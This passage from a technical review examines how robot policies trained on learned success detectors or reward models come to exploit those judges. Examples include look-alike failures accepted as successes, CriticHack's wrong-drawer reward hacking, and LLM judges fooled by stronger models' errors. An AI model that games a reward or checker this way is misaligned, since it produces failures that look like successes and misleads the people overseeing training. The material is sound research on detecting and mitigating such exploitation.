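Language models offer some evidence about neural systems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge all the answers without seeing the correct solutions. When a stronger model had written the answers, the judges rejected a far smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones.

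As models get stronger, their errors themselves seem to become more convincing. The reason doesn't seem to be that stronger models make their mistakes on harder problems, since a problem's difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges rejected.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, cites one such judge that rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them got stronger. The share fell from 68% to 17%, which means the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. The survey also notes that almost all published error rates for these checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, much like the tray test that contained only high hovers.

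These comparisons are between different models, not successive versions of one model in training. A wrong argument in text also differs from a cube hidden behind a rim. The parallel makes coverage shift more plausible for neural robot policies, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

### Do robots lose the obvious failures first?

Researchers know fairly well which types of failure detectors tend to miss. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned detector caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress and 85% of those with the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object and left it in the wrong state or place. A policy that learns to stop freezing but still misplaces objects would leave this detector with the type of failure it misses most.

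Navasardyan and colleagues informally inspected detector errors and came away with a similar impression. The detectors usually caught a wrong object or color but usually missed an object released in the wrong place. They also often missed slipped grasps, which doesn't fully match Guardian's 89% detection rate for imprecise grasps and pushes.

It is less clear whether policies stop making the easy failures first. *RoboCoEvo*, by Qi and colleagues, provides some of the best data on this. The study retrains neural policies in simulation, using an AI agent that writes programs to sort failures by type and programs to demonstrate how to recover from each type. The policy then trains on the successful recoveries.

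Some of the failures that disappeared in the first round were blatant. In one task, the robot hovered over a bell without pressing it in 69% of episodes, and this never happened after training. In the second round, one of the largest improvements was in a subtler failure, hanging a mug with its handle up, which fell from 37% to 22%. But another was in a very obvious one, stalling with full hands in front of closed drawers, which fell from 60% to 30%. The order in which failures disappear also depends on which ones the agent chose to correct, so these examples don't show what ordinary training would remove first.

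### Detection programs that go out of date

*RoboCoEvo* gives clearer evidence that a fixed set of failure programs can become outdated within one round, though the drop in accuracy varied by benchmark. The last three columns show the share of failed episodes that the programs classified correctly by failure type.

| Benchmark | Policy's success rate, before and after round 1 | Original programs, original policy | Original programs, retrained policy | Revised programs, retrained policy |
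|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K, long household tasks | 23% → 29% | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two-armed tabletop tasks | 79% → 90% | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa, kitchen tasks | 79% → 88% | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The original programs worked on 94% or more of the first policy's failures, although the agent had reviewed only some of them. On BEHAVIOR-1K, it reviewed 20 failures per task out of roughly 38 on average. Familiarity with the examples is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. The recovery after revision is less impressive because Qi and colleagues tested the revised programs on the same episodes the agent had used to revise them.

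These programs lost coverage because the retrained policy failed in ways that the agent had not described. They read the simulator's exact record, so camera angles and hidden gaps did not contribute. A success detector with a camera could face both unfamiliar failures and ambiguous pictures.

In one case from the same study, the absolute number of unexplained failures rose. On RoboTwin's separate test episodes, the failure rate fell from 20.9% to 10.0% after the first round, but the share of failures that the original programs couldn't explain rose from about 10% to 40%. Multiplying the two (m = b · c) shows that unexplained failures nearly doubled, from 2.1% of episodes before training to 4.0% after. This isn't a general rule either, because unexplained failures on RoboCasa fell from 2.8% to 1.4%.

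Failures can change greatly while the success rate stays at zero. One BEHAVIOR-1K task is to take a jar out of a cabinet, open it, fetch a sausage and put the sausage in the jar. The original policy failed to get the jar out of the cabinet in 51% of episodes. After two rounds, that figure was 3%, and in 79% of episodes the robot opened the lid and reached the sausage. It still never finished the task. Because every episode fails, any increase in the share of failures that a detector accepts is an equal increase in false successes. If the detector is more likely to mistake an open jar next to a sausage for success than a closed cabinet, this kind of progress would make the training data worse.

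In *RoboEvo²*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for longer, in which a coding agent repaired failed attempts and a policy learned from the repairs. Over eight rounds on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark with altered tasks and object positions, the policy's success rate without the agent's help rose from 11.0% to 84.1%. A success check selected the training episodes, but the study does not report the check's accuracy in any round, so it does not directly measure coverage shift.

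Its closest evidence is a comparison in which the policy kept learning while the agent's skills, memory and rules stayed fixed. This policy trailed the one trained with an evolving agent by 9.8 points after one round and by 18.7 points after three (33.6% against 52.3%). The gap may have widened because the fixed tools became less suited to the remaining failures, but the evolving agent also acquired new skills in each round, which could have the same effect.

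Liu and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could replace the success check. If it did, a frozen detector would have to classify attempts by both the policy that fails nine times in ten and the one that fails one time in six, and its labels would determine what the policy learns next.

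## How training on the detector's verdicts favors failures that fool it

When a fleet trains on the detector's verdicts, the detector's mistakes shape the policy, which is a separate problem from coverage shift. Over several rounds, this training removes the failures that the detector recognizes and keeps the ones it labels as successes.

### Copying the accepted episodes

Suppose a policy imitates accepted episodes perfectly, so that each kind of outcome is as common in the next round as it was in the accepted data. Let p_t(k) be the share of episodes in round t that end in outcome k, and let a(k) be the share of those episodes that the detector accepts. Then:

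p_{t+1}(k) = p_t(k) · a(k) / A_t

A_t is the share of all episodes that the detector accepts in round t. An outcome becomes more common if the detector accepts episodes with that outcome at a rate above A_t.

A hypothetical policy produces three kinds of episodes. Half are successes, and the detector accepts 95% of them. Look-alike failures, such as a cube held just above the tray floor, make up 5% of episodes, and the detector accepts 90% of them. The other 45% of episodes are plain failures, such as a dropped cube, and the detector accepts 5% of them.

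| Round | Successes | Look-alike failures | Plain failures | False acceptance rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 0.14 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 87.6% | 8.3% | 4.1% | 0.62 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 91.6% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 0.88 | 0.922 |

The false acceptance rate grows more than sixfold in two rounds, although the detector's response to each kind of outcome hasn't changed. Precision still rises because the odds of success grow even faster, but the improvement has almost stopped by round 3. With perfect labels, this idealized policy would have succeeded every time from round 2 on.

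Look-alike failures come to outnumber successes only if the detector accepts them more often than it accepts successes. If it accepts 90% of look-alikes and 95% of successes, each round multiplies the ratio of look-alikes to successes by 0.90 / 0.95, and the ratio takes 13 rounds to halve. If the two rates were swapped, look-alikes would need 43 rounds to become as common as successes. With acceptance rates this close, an operator would mostly see look-alikes persist at a low level.

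Theory from language models gives a similar threshold for reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a model that gets rewards from an imperfect checker. The result depends on J = R − F, the checker's recall minus its false acceptance rate. If p is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

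Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. The team confirmed this threshold by using artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They conclude that as long as J stays positive, checker errors slow learning but don't change its final result.

That conclusion assumes constant error rates. In the example above, J falls from 0.82 in the first round to 0.07 in the third, so learning would become very slow. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

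Some evidence suggests that real checker errors don't compound. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained code-writing models on test suites that let some wrong programs pass. The share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat in two of three groups of runs and drifted down in the third. Although the errors didn't grow on average, nearly half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

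### Real verdicts against shuffled ones

The detector's accuracy in later rounds depends more on whether it keeps misjudging the same kind of failure than on how many errors it makes in any one round.

If the detector in the example accepted just as many failures in each batch, but at random, look-alikes would have no advantage over plain failures, and the false acceptance rate would stay at 0.135. Precision would rise from 0.876 to 0.980 to 0.997, instead of from 0.876 to 0.916 to 0.922. Neither precision nor the false acceptance rate would distinguish the two detectors in round 1.

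Guan and colleagues ran a version of this comparison in their simulator, with the same kind of scripted policy as in the tray experiment. They tested eight settings, combining two tasks (putting a cube in a tray and stacking one cube on another), two cameras (low front and oblique) and two detectors (the Qwen models with 8 and 27 billion parameters).

In one condition, the training program kept the attempts that the detector accepted. In the control, it first shuffled the verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This preserved how many successes and failures were accepted in each batch but randomized which ones. After six rounds of 100 attempts, the simulator scored 100 new attempts. The team repeated this with five random seeds.

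The table shows how often the final policy made the failures the team had chosen to track in each setting. "Behind" means the cube lies on the table behind the target, and "edge" means it ends up at the target's edge.

| Detector, task and camera | Failures tracked | Real verdicts | Shuffled verdicts | Difference in points (95% interval) | Task success, real / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
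| 8B, tray, front | behind | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) | 75.8% / 92.8% |
| 27B, tray, oblique | edge, hover | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) | 83.4% / 88.2% |
| 27B, stack, oblique | hover | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) | 87.0% / 93.6% |
| 8B, stack, oblique | hover | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) | 85.6% / 93.8% |
| 8B, stack, front | behind, hover | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) | 92.4% / 94.4% |
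| 8B, tray, oblique | edge, hover | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | 96.4% / 97.0% |
| 27B, stack, front | behind | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) | 95.2% / 95.2% |
| 27B, tray, front | hover | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) | 94.4% / 95.0% |

In the worst setting, the low front camera doesn't clearly show whether a cube is in the tray or on the table behind it. In a test before training, the detector accepted all 17 failures in which the cube was behind the tray, and all 51 successes. When the detector accepts both at the same rate, filtering by its verdicts can't make these failures rarer relative to successes. The final count of these failures still varied widely with the random seed, from 0 to 31 per 100 attempts across the five seeds.

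Only four of the eight intervals lie clearly above zero, and the team did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons. The control is also imperfect. From the second round on, the two conditions have trained on different attempts and produce different batches, so the detector's total number of errors can differ between them.

Training on a detector's verdicts usually still helps. In an earlier version of the experiment, it made the tracked failures rarer than in the starting policy in six of the seven settings with a known blind spot, by 2.2 to 14.6 percentage points. In the seventh, which used the 8B detector with the tray and the front camera, they rose by 7.8 points. In most settings, then, the decline was slower than true labels would have produced. Random errors at rates matched to the detector's changed the tracked failures by no more than 1.4 points compared with true labels.

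The one-seed pilot with a diffusion policy showed almost no harm from training on the detector's verdicts. After one round of retraining on the stacking task, success rose from 77.5% to 97.5% with true labels and to 97.0% with the 8B detector's verdicts. But retraining on randomly selected attempts raised it to 93.5%, which left little room for the labels to make a difference. One round is also too few to show a selection effect that builds up over several.

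### Why fixed acceptance rates forecast badly

Measuring a detector's acceptance rate for each failure type once and then applying the recursion can greatly underestimate how common some failures become in later rounds. Guan and colleagues tried this method after the fact, using acceptance rates from a fixed set of test images. For the 27B detector with the tray and the oblique camera, the recursion predicted that 0.3% of final attempts would be edge or hover failures, but 16.0% were.

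Across all eight settings and all later rounds, the recursion's forecast was off by 5.1 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change was off by 7.8 points, so the recursion helped somewhat. Using acceptance rates from the policy's own first round reduced the recursion's average error to 3.9 points.

The forecasts fail mainly because a(k) doesn't stay constant. In the setting with the 16.0% failure rate, the detector accepted the tracked failures 0.45 times as often as successes in the fixed test set. This ratio was 0.82 in the policy's first round and 0.97 in its fifth. The failures had the same names throughout, but the policy was making versions that looked more like successes. The ratio can also fall. With the 27B detector, stacking and the front camera, it was 0.71 in the test set and 0.07 in the policy's first round.

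The recursion's repeated multiplication by acceptance rates makes sense only for something that the policy reproduces with variation, such as a commanded height that leads to different images in different scenes. A detector that always gives the same verdict on the same image has an acceptance rate of 0 or 1 for that image, so filtering the same set a second time changes nothing. Real training also doesn't copy the accepted data exactly. The recursion is useful for understanding which outcomes selection favors, but a forecast needs acceptance rates from the current policy, and those may be out of date a round later.

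### When the detector's score is the reward

Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that the detector scores highly, so it has more chances to find the detector's mistakes than training that only copies accepted episodes.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) warned that a learning robot can exploit a success classifier just as it can exploit a badly designed reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) described how this happens. The policy reaches situations unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier wrongly labels some of them as successes. Because training pushes the policy toward high scores, these false successes do much more harm than successes the classifier misses. To counter this, both papers trained the classifier on situations the policy had reached,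 and the 2019 paper also had people label the highest-scoring ones.

The problem persists with larger models. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared several reward models for robot learning and found that general-purpose ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, failed mainly because the policy learned to raise the progress they predicted without solving the task. An operator can catch this by checking whether true success rises along with the score. *CriticHack* examines a case where this check passes even though the policy is learning to fool the detector.

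### Which outcomes a reward makes more common

*CriticHack* explains its results with a rule that follows from a standard training objective. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained policy often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

maximize E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E_π[r] is the average reward under the new policy π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution takes three steps:

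1. Define a new distribution over episodes τ by multiplying each episode's original probability by an exponential of its reward: π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^{r(τ)/β} / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Substituting this into the objective turns it into −β · KL(π ‖ π_β) + β · log Z.
3. The second term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_β.

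This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. It has the same form as the filtering recursion, with e^{r/β} in place of the acceptance rate. For a kind of outcome c that had the share p₀(c) under the starting policy, the new share is:

p_β(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[e^{r/β} | c] / E₀[e^{r/β}]

When optimization is weak, β is large and e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, which gives:

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (E₀[r | c] − E₀[r]) / β)

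An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward under the starting policy is above the average of the episodes it is compared with, which in the simplest case means all episodes. A failure can become more common even if it scores lower than successes, as long as it scores higher than the average episode, which is easy when most episodes are obvious failures with scores near zero.

Under strong optimization, the detector's highest scores matter more than its average scores. If most of the attempts that receive the highest scores are failures, training eventually replaces successes with failures.

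The rule also suggests that look-alikes' growth under weak optimization can be temporary. As plain failures disappear, the average score rises, and a look-alike that scores slightly below successes will eventually fall below it. In the filtering example, the detector accepts look-alikes at a rate of 0.90, which is far above the overall rate in round 1 (0.54) but just below it in round 2 (0.91). If a look-alike scores above successes, the average stays below its score, so its growth does not reverse.

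### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment in *CriticHack*, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer further open and doesn't complete the task. The robot uses a diffusion policy pretrained on demonstrations, and the reward is the success probability that Robometer computes from eight frames.

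The experimenters trained the policy five times with this reward and five times with the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run took 5,040 episodes, and they tested each trained policy on the same 512 scenes. They then did three runs with another reward model, RoboReward-8B. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

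| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The task, starting policy and training method were the same in each case, so the reward caused the difference.

The scores fit the tilt rule. Under the starting policy, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, both far above the 0.32 average for all episodes, so both became more common with training. The experimenters reweighted the starting policy's episodes to match the reward gain from training. This tilt predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

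Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced plain failures. In a second study, with a different drawer layout and starting policy, the experimenters compared the same scenes before and after training. Over five runs, 302 plain failures turned into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure mostly reflected plain failures, which made up 352 of the 424 failures in the test.

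Robometer recognized the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. It scored nearly every episode close to zero when the instruction was to pick up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored episodes that opened the middle drawer higher than those that opened the top one.

The effect carried over to a real robot. Three policies from each kind of training ran for 40 trials each on a Franka arm. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The gap between the last two is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. All training took place in simulation, so these trials don't show how fast the effect would build up in a fleet that trains on its own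 real episodes.

The effect also isn't universal. In a smaller experiment, the policy stayed frozen and training only chose among 24 fixed sets of random noise to feed it. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings, which covered two tasks and two reward models. On the drawer task with Robometer, they increased in all five runs. In two of those runs, strong optimization led training to settle on the highest-scoring noise sets. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4.

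### Precision can fall while success rises

The reward that Robometer's developers recommend ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. *Robometer* (2026) reports 18 correct success signals and no false ones in the developers' own robot learning test. In 4,464 drawer episodes, however, *CriticHack* found that the prediction passed this threshold in 73.4% of successes, 89.4% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures.

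Training on the recommended reward raised success by 5.7 points, from 17.2% to 22.9%, and wrong-object failures by 11.1 points, from 14.1% to 25.2%. Combining these shares with the firing rates shows what would happen to precision if an operator used the same test to choose training data. Counting only successes and wrong-object failures:

- Before training, precision is 0.172 × 0.734 / (0.172 × 0.734 + 0.141 × 0.894) = 0.50.
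- After training, it is 0.229 × 0.734 / (0.229 × 0.734 + 0.252 × 0.894) = 0.43.

Including the other failures lowers the precision figures slightly, to 0.48 and 0.42. When recall is constant, precision falls if the false acceptance rate rises by a larger factor than the odds of success. Here the false acceptance rate rose about 1.8-fold, from 0.17 to 0.30, while the odds of success rose about 1.4-fold, so precision fell even though the policy improved.

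This is only an illustration. The firing rates come from the experiment with fixed noise sets, which used a different starting policy and drawer layout, so they may not hold for the policies trained on the recommended reward. Nobody measured precision directly before and after this training.

The firing rates would do even more harm in a fleet that imitates accepted episodes over many rounds. The detector accepts wrong-object failures more often than successes, which is the condition under which failures take over in the filtering recursion. If the rates stayed the same, the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes would grow by a factor of about 1.2 each round.

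### Predicting the effect before training

The tilt rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so *CriticHack* could also test it in advance. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer scored stacks made from the second position higher, whichever cube the robot used.

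From this, the experimenters predicted whether decoy stacks would become more common in each of three setups. With a nearly red decoy in the second position, they predicted an increase, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. With the two cubes swapped, they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. The third setup kept the target in the first position but used a blue decoy in some episodes and a nearly red one in others. Robometer distinguished the target from the blue decoy better than from the nearly red one, and its scores across both decoys were higher for the target's position. The experimenters again predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

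Swapping the positions of two cubes thus reversed the result, even though the detector and the kind of failure stayed the same. No one could have predicted this from the detector's overall accuracy.

The experimenters turned the rule into a check that an operator can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each episode a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
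3. Score each episode with the planned reward.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. If it is higher, expect them to become more common.

The check used between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the experimenters had made seven of them before training. The table shows the seven studies with both mean scores available. It compares the mean score for wrong-object failures with the mean for all episodes on the drawer task and with the mean for successes on the stacking task.

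| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing episodes | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | more | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | more | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recommended reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | more | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | more | 17% → 20% |
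| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | more | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

The small rise from 14% to 16% doesn't count against the check, because training on the simulator's own measure produced the same change.

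Nine out of nine is impressive, but the studies cover only two tasks and one family of failures. The check would miss a failure that nobody has defined, or one that the starting policy never makes and that appears only later in training. In a fleet, the check also applies only to the policy that produced the episodes, because retraining may change both the scores of the remaining failures and the average they have to exceed.

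### Taking away the credit for the wrong object

Training more gently would delay the rise in wrong-object failures without preventing it, and it would also slow the gains in success. In the second drawer study, these failures had already risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training, and the increase reached 3.8 points by the end.

*CriticHack* instead changes the frames that Robometer scores. After each simulated episode, the program takes the eight moments that Robometer scores and moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position. It then renders the frames again and has Robometer score them. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets little credit for moving it.

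On the drawer task, this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about as much as the simulator's own measure did. In the stacking setup where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer score.

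The effect came from putting the objects back. When the experimenters rendered the frames again without moving anything, wrong-object failures increased as before. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 episodes. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them.

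The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each moment of an episode. A fleet that learns from real recordings can't go back and move a drawer in an episode it has already recorded. The method also wouldn't help with a hovering cube or a cube behind the tray, because in those failures the robot moved the right object but left it in the wrong place.

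## What multi-round robot improvement studies show

Most researchers who retrain a robot policy for several rounds are trying to improve the policy, and they rarely track errors in the success labels. Their results are still useful here because some of them used labels that were correct or nearly correct. If improvement stalls even with accurate labels, a stall in a real fleet is weak evidence that its success detector has drifted.

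Four studies cover the main ways to label success. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* used labels from a simulator or from a simple script that the team had checked by hand. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) used a learned detector and froze it before the robots began to practice. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) updated a learned reward model once, on episodes that people had annotated, then kept it fixed for three rounds. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) had people judge the outcomes. The table also includes two simulation studies from earlier sections.

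| Study | Rounds | Source of success labels | Detector during the loop | Were its errors tracked? | Policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* | 2 to 4 | Simulator or script | Fixed | Script checked by hand, errors near zero | Mostly flat after the first round or two |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, real robots | Many short ones in about 20 hours | Learned prediction of steps left | Frozen | No error rates given | About 62% → 88% |
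| Chen and colleagues, main method | 3 | Learned reward model | Updated once, then fixed | One score per task | Rose on all three tests |
| Chen and colleagues, comparison | 3 | People | None | Not applicable | Flat on two tests, lower on one |
| Amin and colleagues | 2 | People | None | Not applicable | Rose on both tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | Continuous updates | Learned detector | Trained in advance | Yes | About 55% → 70%, then a decline |
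| Guan and colleagues, simulation | 6 | Vision-language model | Frozen | Yes | 76% to 96% at the end, depending on the setting |

Only two of the studies, both in simulation, tracked a learned detector's errors as the policy changed. Both set out to study the detector, and their simulators recorded the true outcome of every episode. Neither of the real-robot studies with a learned judge appears to report the judge's precision round by round. The eight-round simulation study by Liu and colleagues doesn't report the accuracy of its success check either. These studies are a small selection of published work, so they can't show how common this omission is in the field.

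A detector can get much worse at recognizing failures while most of the episodes it accepts are still successes, so a rising robot success rate doesn't show that the detector is still accurate.

### Flat results with correct labels

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* tested the simplest form of the loop:

1. Train a policy on a few human demonstrations.
2. Run it until it has produced a set number of successes, and discard the failures.
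3. Train a new policy from scratch, drawing half of the training data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's successes.
4. Repeat, replacing the old robot episodes with new ones.

In simulation, the simulator labeled the episodes. On the real robot, a script checked the color of a few pixels at the hook or peg where the object should end up, and the gripper also had to stay open for five time steps. The team verified by hand that the script made almost no errors.

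The table shows success rates in percent. Each simulated figure comes from 200 trials and each real one from 100.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can in basket, simulated | 2 | 16.5 | 45.5 | 60 | 78 | |
| Soup can in basket, simulated | 5 | 54.5 | 84 | 82.5 | 82 | |
| Book in caddy, simulated | 2 | 40.5 | 40 | 37.5 | 44 | |
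| Book in caddy, simulated | 5 | 51.5 | 64 | 74.3 | 72 | |
| Square nut on peg, simulated | 10 | 15.5 | 17 | 13 | 21 | 18.5 |
| Square nut on peg, simulated | 50 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| Tape on hook, real | 20 | 44 | 55 | 50 | | |
| Nut on peg, real | 50 | 47 | 57 | 46 | | |

Only one policy was still clearly improving in its last round. It had started from two demonstrations of putting the soup can in the basket. After three rounds, it had nearly caught up with the policy that started from five, which peaked in the first round. In the other cases, success stayed flat throughout, leveled off or fell.

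The evidence for the declines is weaker than the evidence for the plateaus. On the real nut task, success dropped by 11 points in the second round, but with 100 trials per policy, the 95% interval for that drop runs from about −3 to 25 points. The drop from 44.5% to 35% on the simulated square nut is borderline, with an interval from about 0 to 19 points. These intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. The square-nut figures call for extra caution because the policy that scored 38.5% here had the same stated amounts of data as one that scored 61.5% in another comparison in the same study.

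Detector drift can't explain these plateaus, because the labels were right. But the study provides little evidence about how a worse detector would have changed the results. The team chose tasks where a script could recognize success, and dropped sock folding partly because they couldn't build a reliable detector for it. A fleet that has to learn tasks like sock folding could face label errors in addition to the same plateaus.

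### A frozen detector on real robots

An earlier self-improving system, RoboCat (2023), reduced the need for verdicts. According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, it did this by relabeling each episode with the goal the robot had actually achieved and adding the episode to the training data. If a robot tries to put a block in a bowl and leaves it beside the bowl, the episode becomes an example of putting a block beside a bowl. They caution that this kind of training doesn't always improve a policy. An operator also still needs a verdict on the original goal to know whether the robot is doing its job.

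Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the original goal and derived both the reward and the success verdict from one learned prediction. They first trained a vision-language model on demonstrations to choose actions and to predict how many time steps remained until the goal. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from camera observation o to goal g, then:

reward = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

success if d(o, g) ≤ s

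An action that reduces the prediction from 30 steps to 28 earns a reward of 2. The robot stops once the prediction reaches s, a very small number of steps, although an operator can also end an episode by hand.

The team froze one copy of the model as the judge and trained another as the policy. In each round, the robots collected 1,024 time steps of experience, the policy made 16 updates, and the program discarded the data. The robots pushed blocks around a table in response to instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". One person supervised three or four robots, putting back blocks that fell off and occasionally shuffling the others, but didn't label any outcomes. After about 20 hours, the success rate had risen from 62–63% to 87–88%.

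The frozen judge also worked on an object it had never seen. The team replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which spins when a robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours on two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%, and the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. This is some of the better evidence that a frozen judge can remain useful while a policy learns new behavior. It doesn't show that the judge's error rates stayed constant, since the policy could have improved despite a growing number of false successes, as one did for a while in the run by Zhang and colleagues.

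The quality of the judge clearly mattered. In simulation, the team started policies from the same kind of checkpoint and changed only the model that computed the rewards. They compared three versions:

- one pretrained on images and text together
- one whose image and text parts had been pretrained separately
- one with no pretraining

All three versions of the judge then learned from robot demonstrations. The jointly pretrained version gave the best results, and the one with no pretraining gave the worst. With 10% or 20% of the demonstrations, the version with no pretraining hardly improved the policy, and its results varied widely between runs. With 20% of the demonstrations, the jointly pretrained version produced a better policy than the separately pretrained one did with 80%.

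In a different experiment, a simulated two-armed robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end. The team therefore added a small reward whenever the simulator's success condition was met. A real robot would need a force sensor, a better view or a person to supply that information. As with the cube hidden by the tray rim, retraining the judge on more images from the same cameras wouldn't solve the problem.

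Ghasemipour and colleagues also report that training beyond the point of best performance can lower the success rate. They suspect that the policy over-optimizes the reward, which would be consistent with it learning to exploit a frozen judge. A judge trained on demonstrations may have seen few failures, which could make it easier to exploit. But without the judge's error rates before and after the peak, nobody can tell whether the decline comes from exploitation or from ordinary instability in reinforcement learning.

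### When human labels did worse than a reward model

Chen and colleagues provide an unusually direct comparison of label sources. Their reward model, SARM2, estimates how much of a task remains at each moment. They used it in a training loop called SPIRAL:

1. A policy learns to imitate human demonstrations.
2. The reward model scores the same demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improves the policy.
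3. People annotate about 100 episodes recorded with the policy from step 1, and the team fine-tunes the reward model on them.
4. For three rounds, the robots collect new episodes, the fixed reward model scores them, and the policy trains on those scores.

The team replaced SARM2's scores in two parallel runs. One used success labels recorded by people, and the other used scores from Robometer, the general-purpose reward model that *CriticHack* also tested. The team fine-tuned Robometer on the same tasks and annotated episodes. All three runs started from the same policy, but each then collected its own episodes. The table shows successes after the third round.

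| Source of rewards | Folding flat shorts | Folding crumpled shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Human success labels | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

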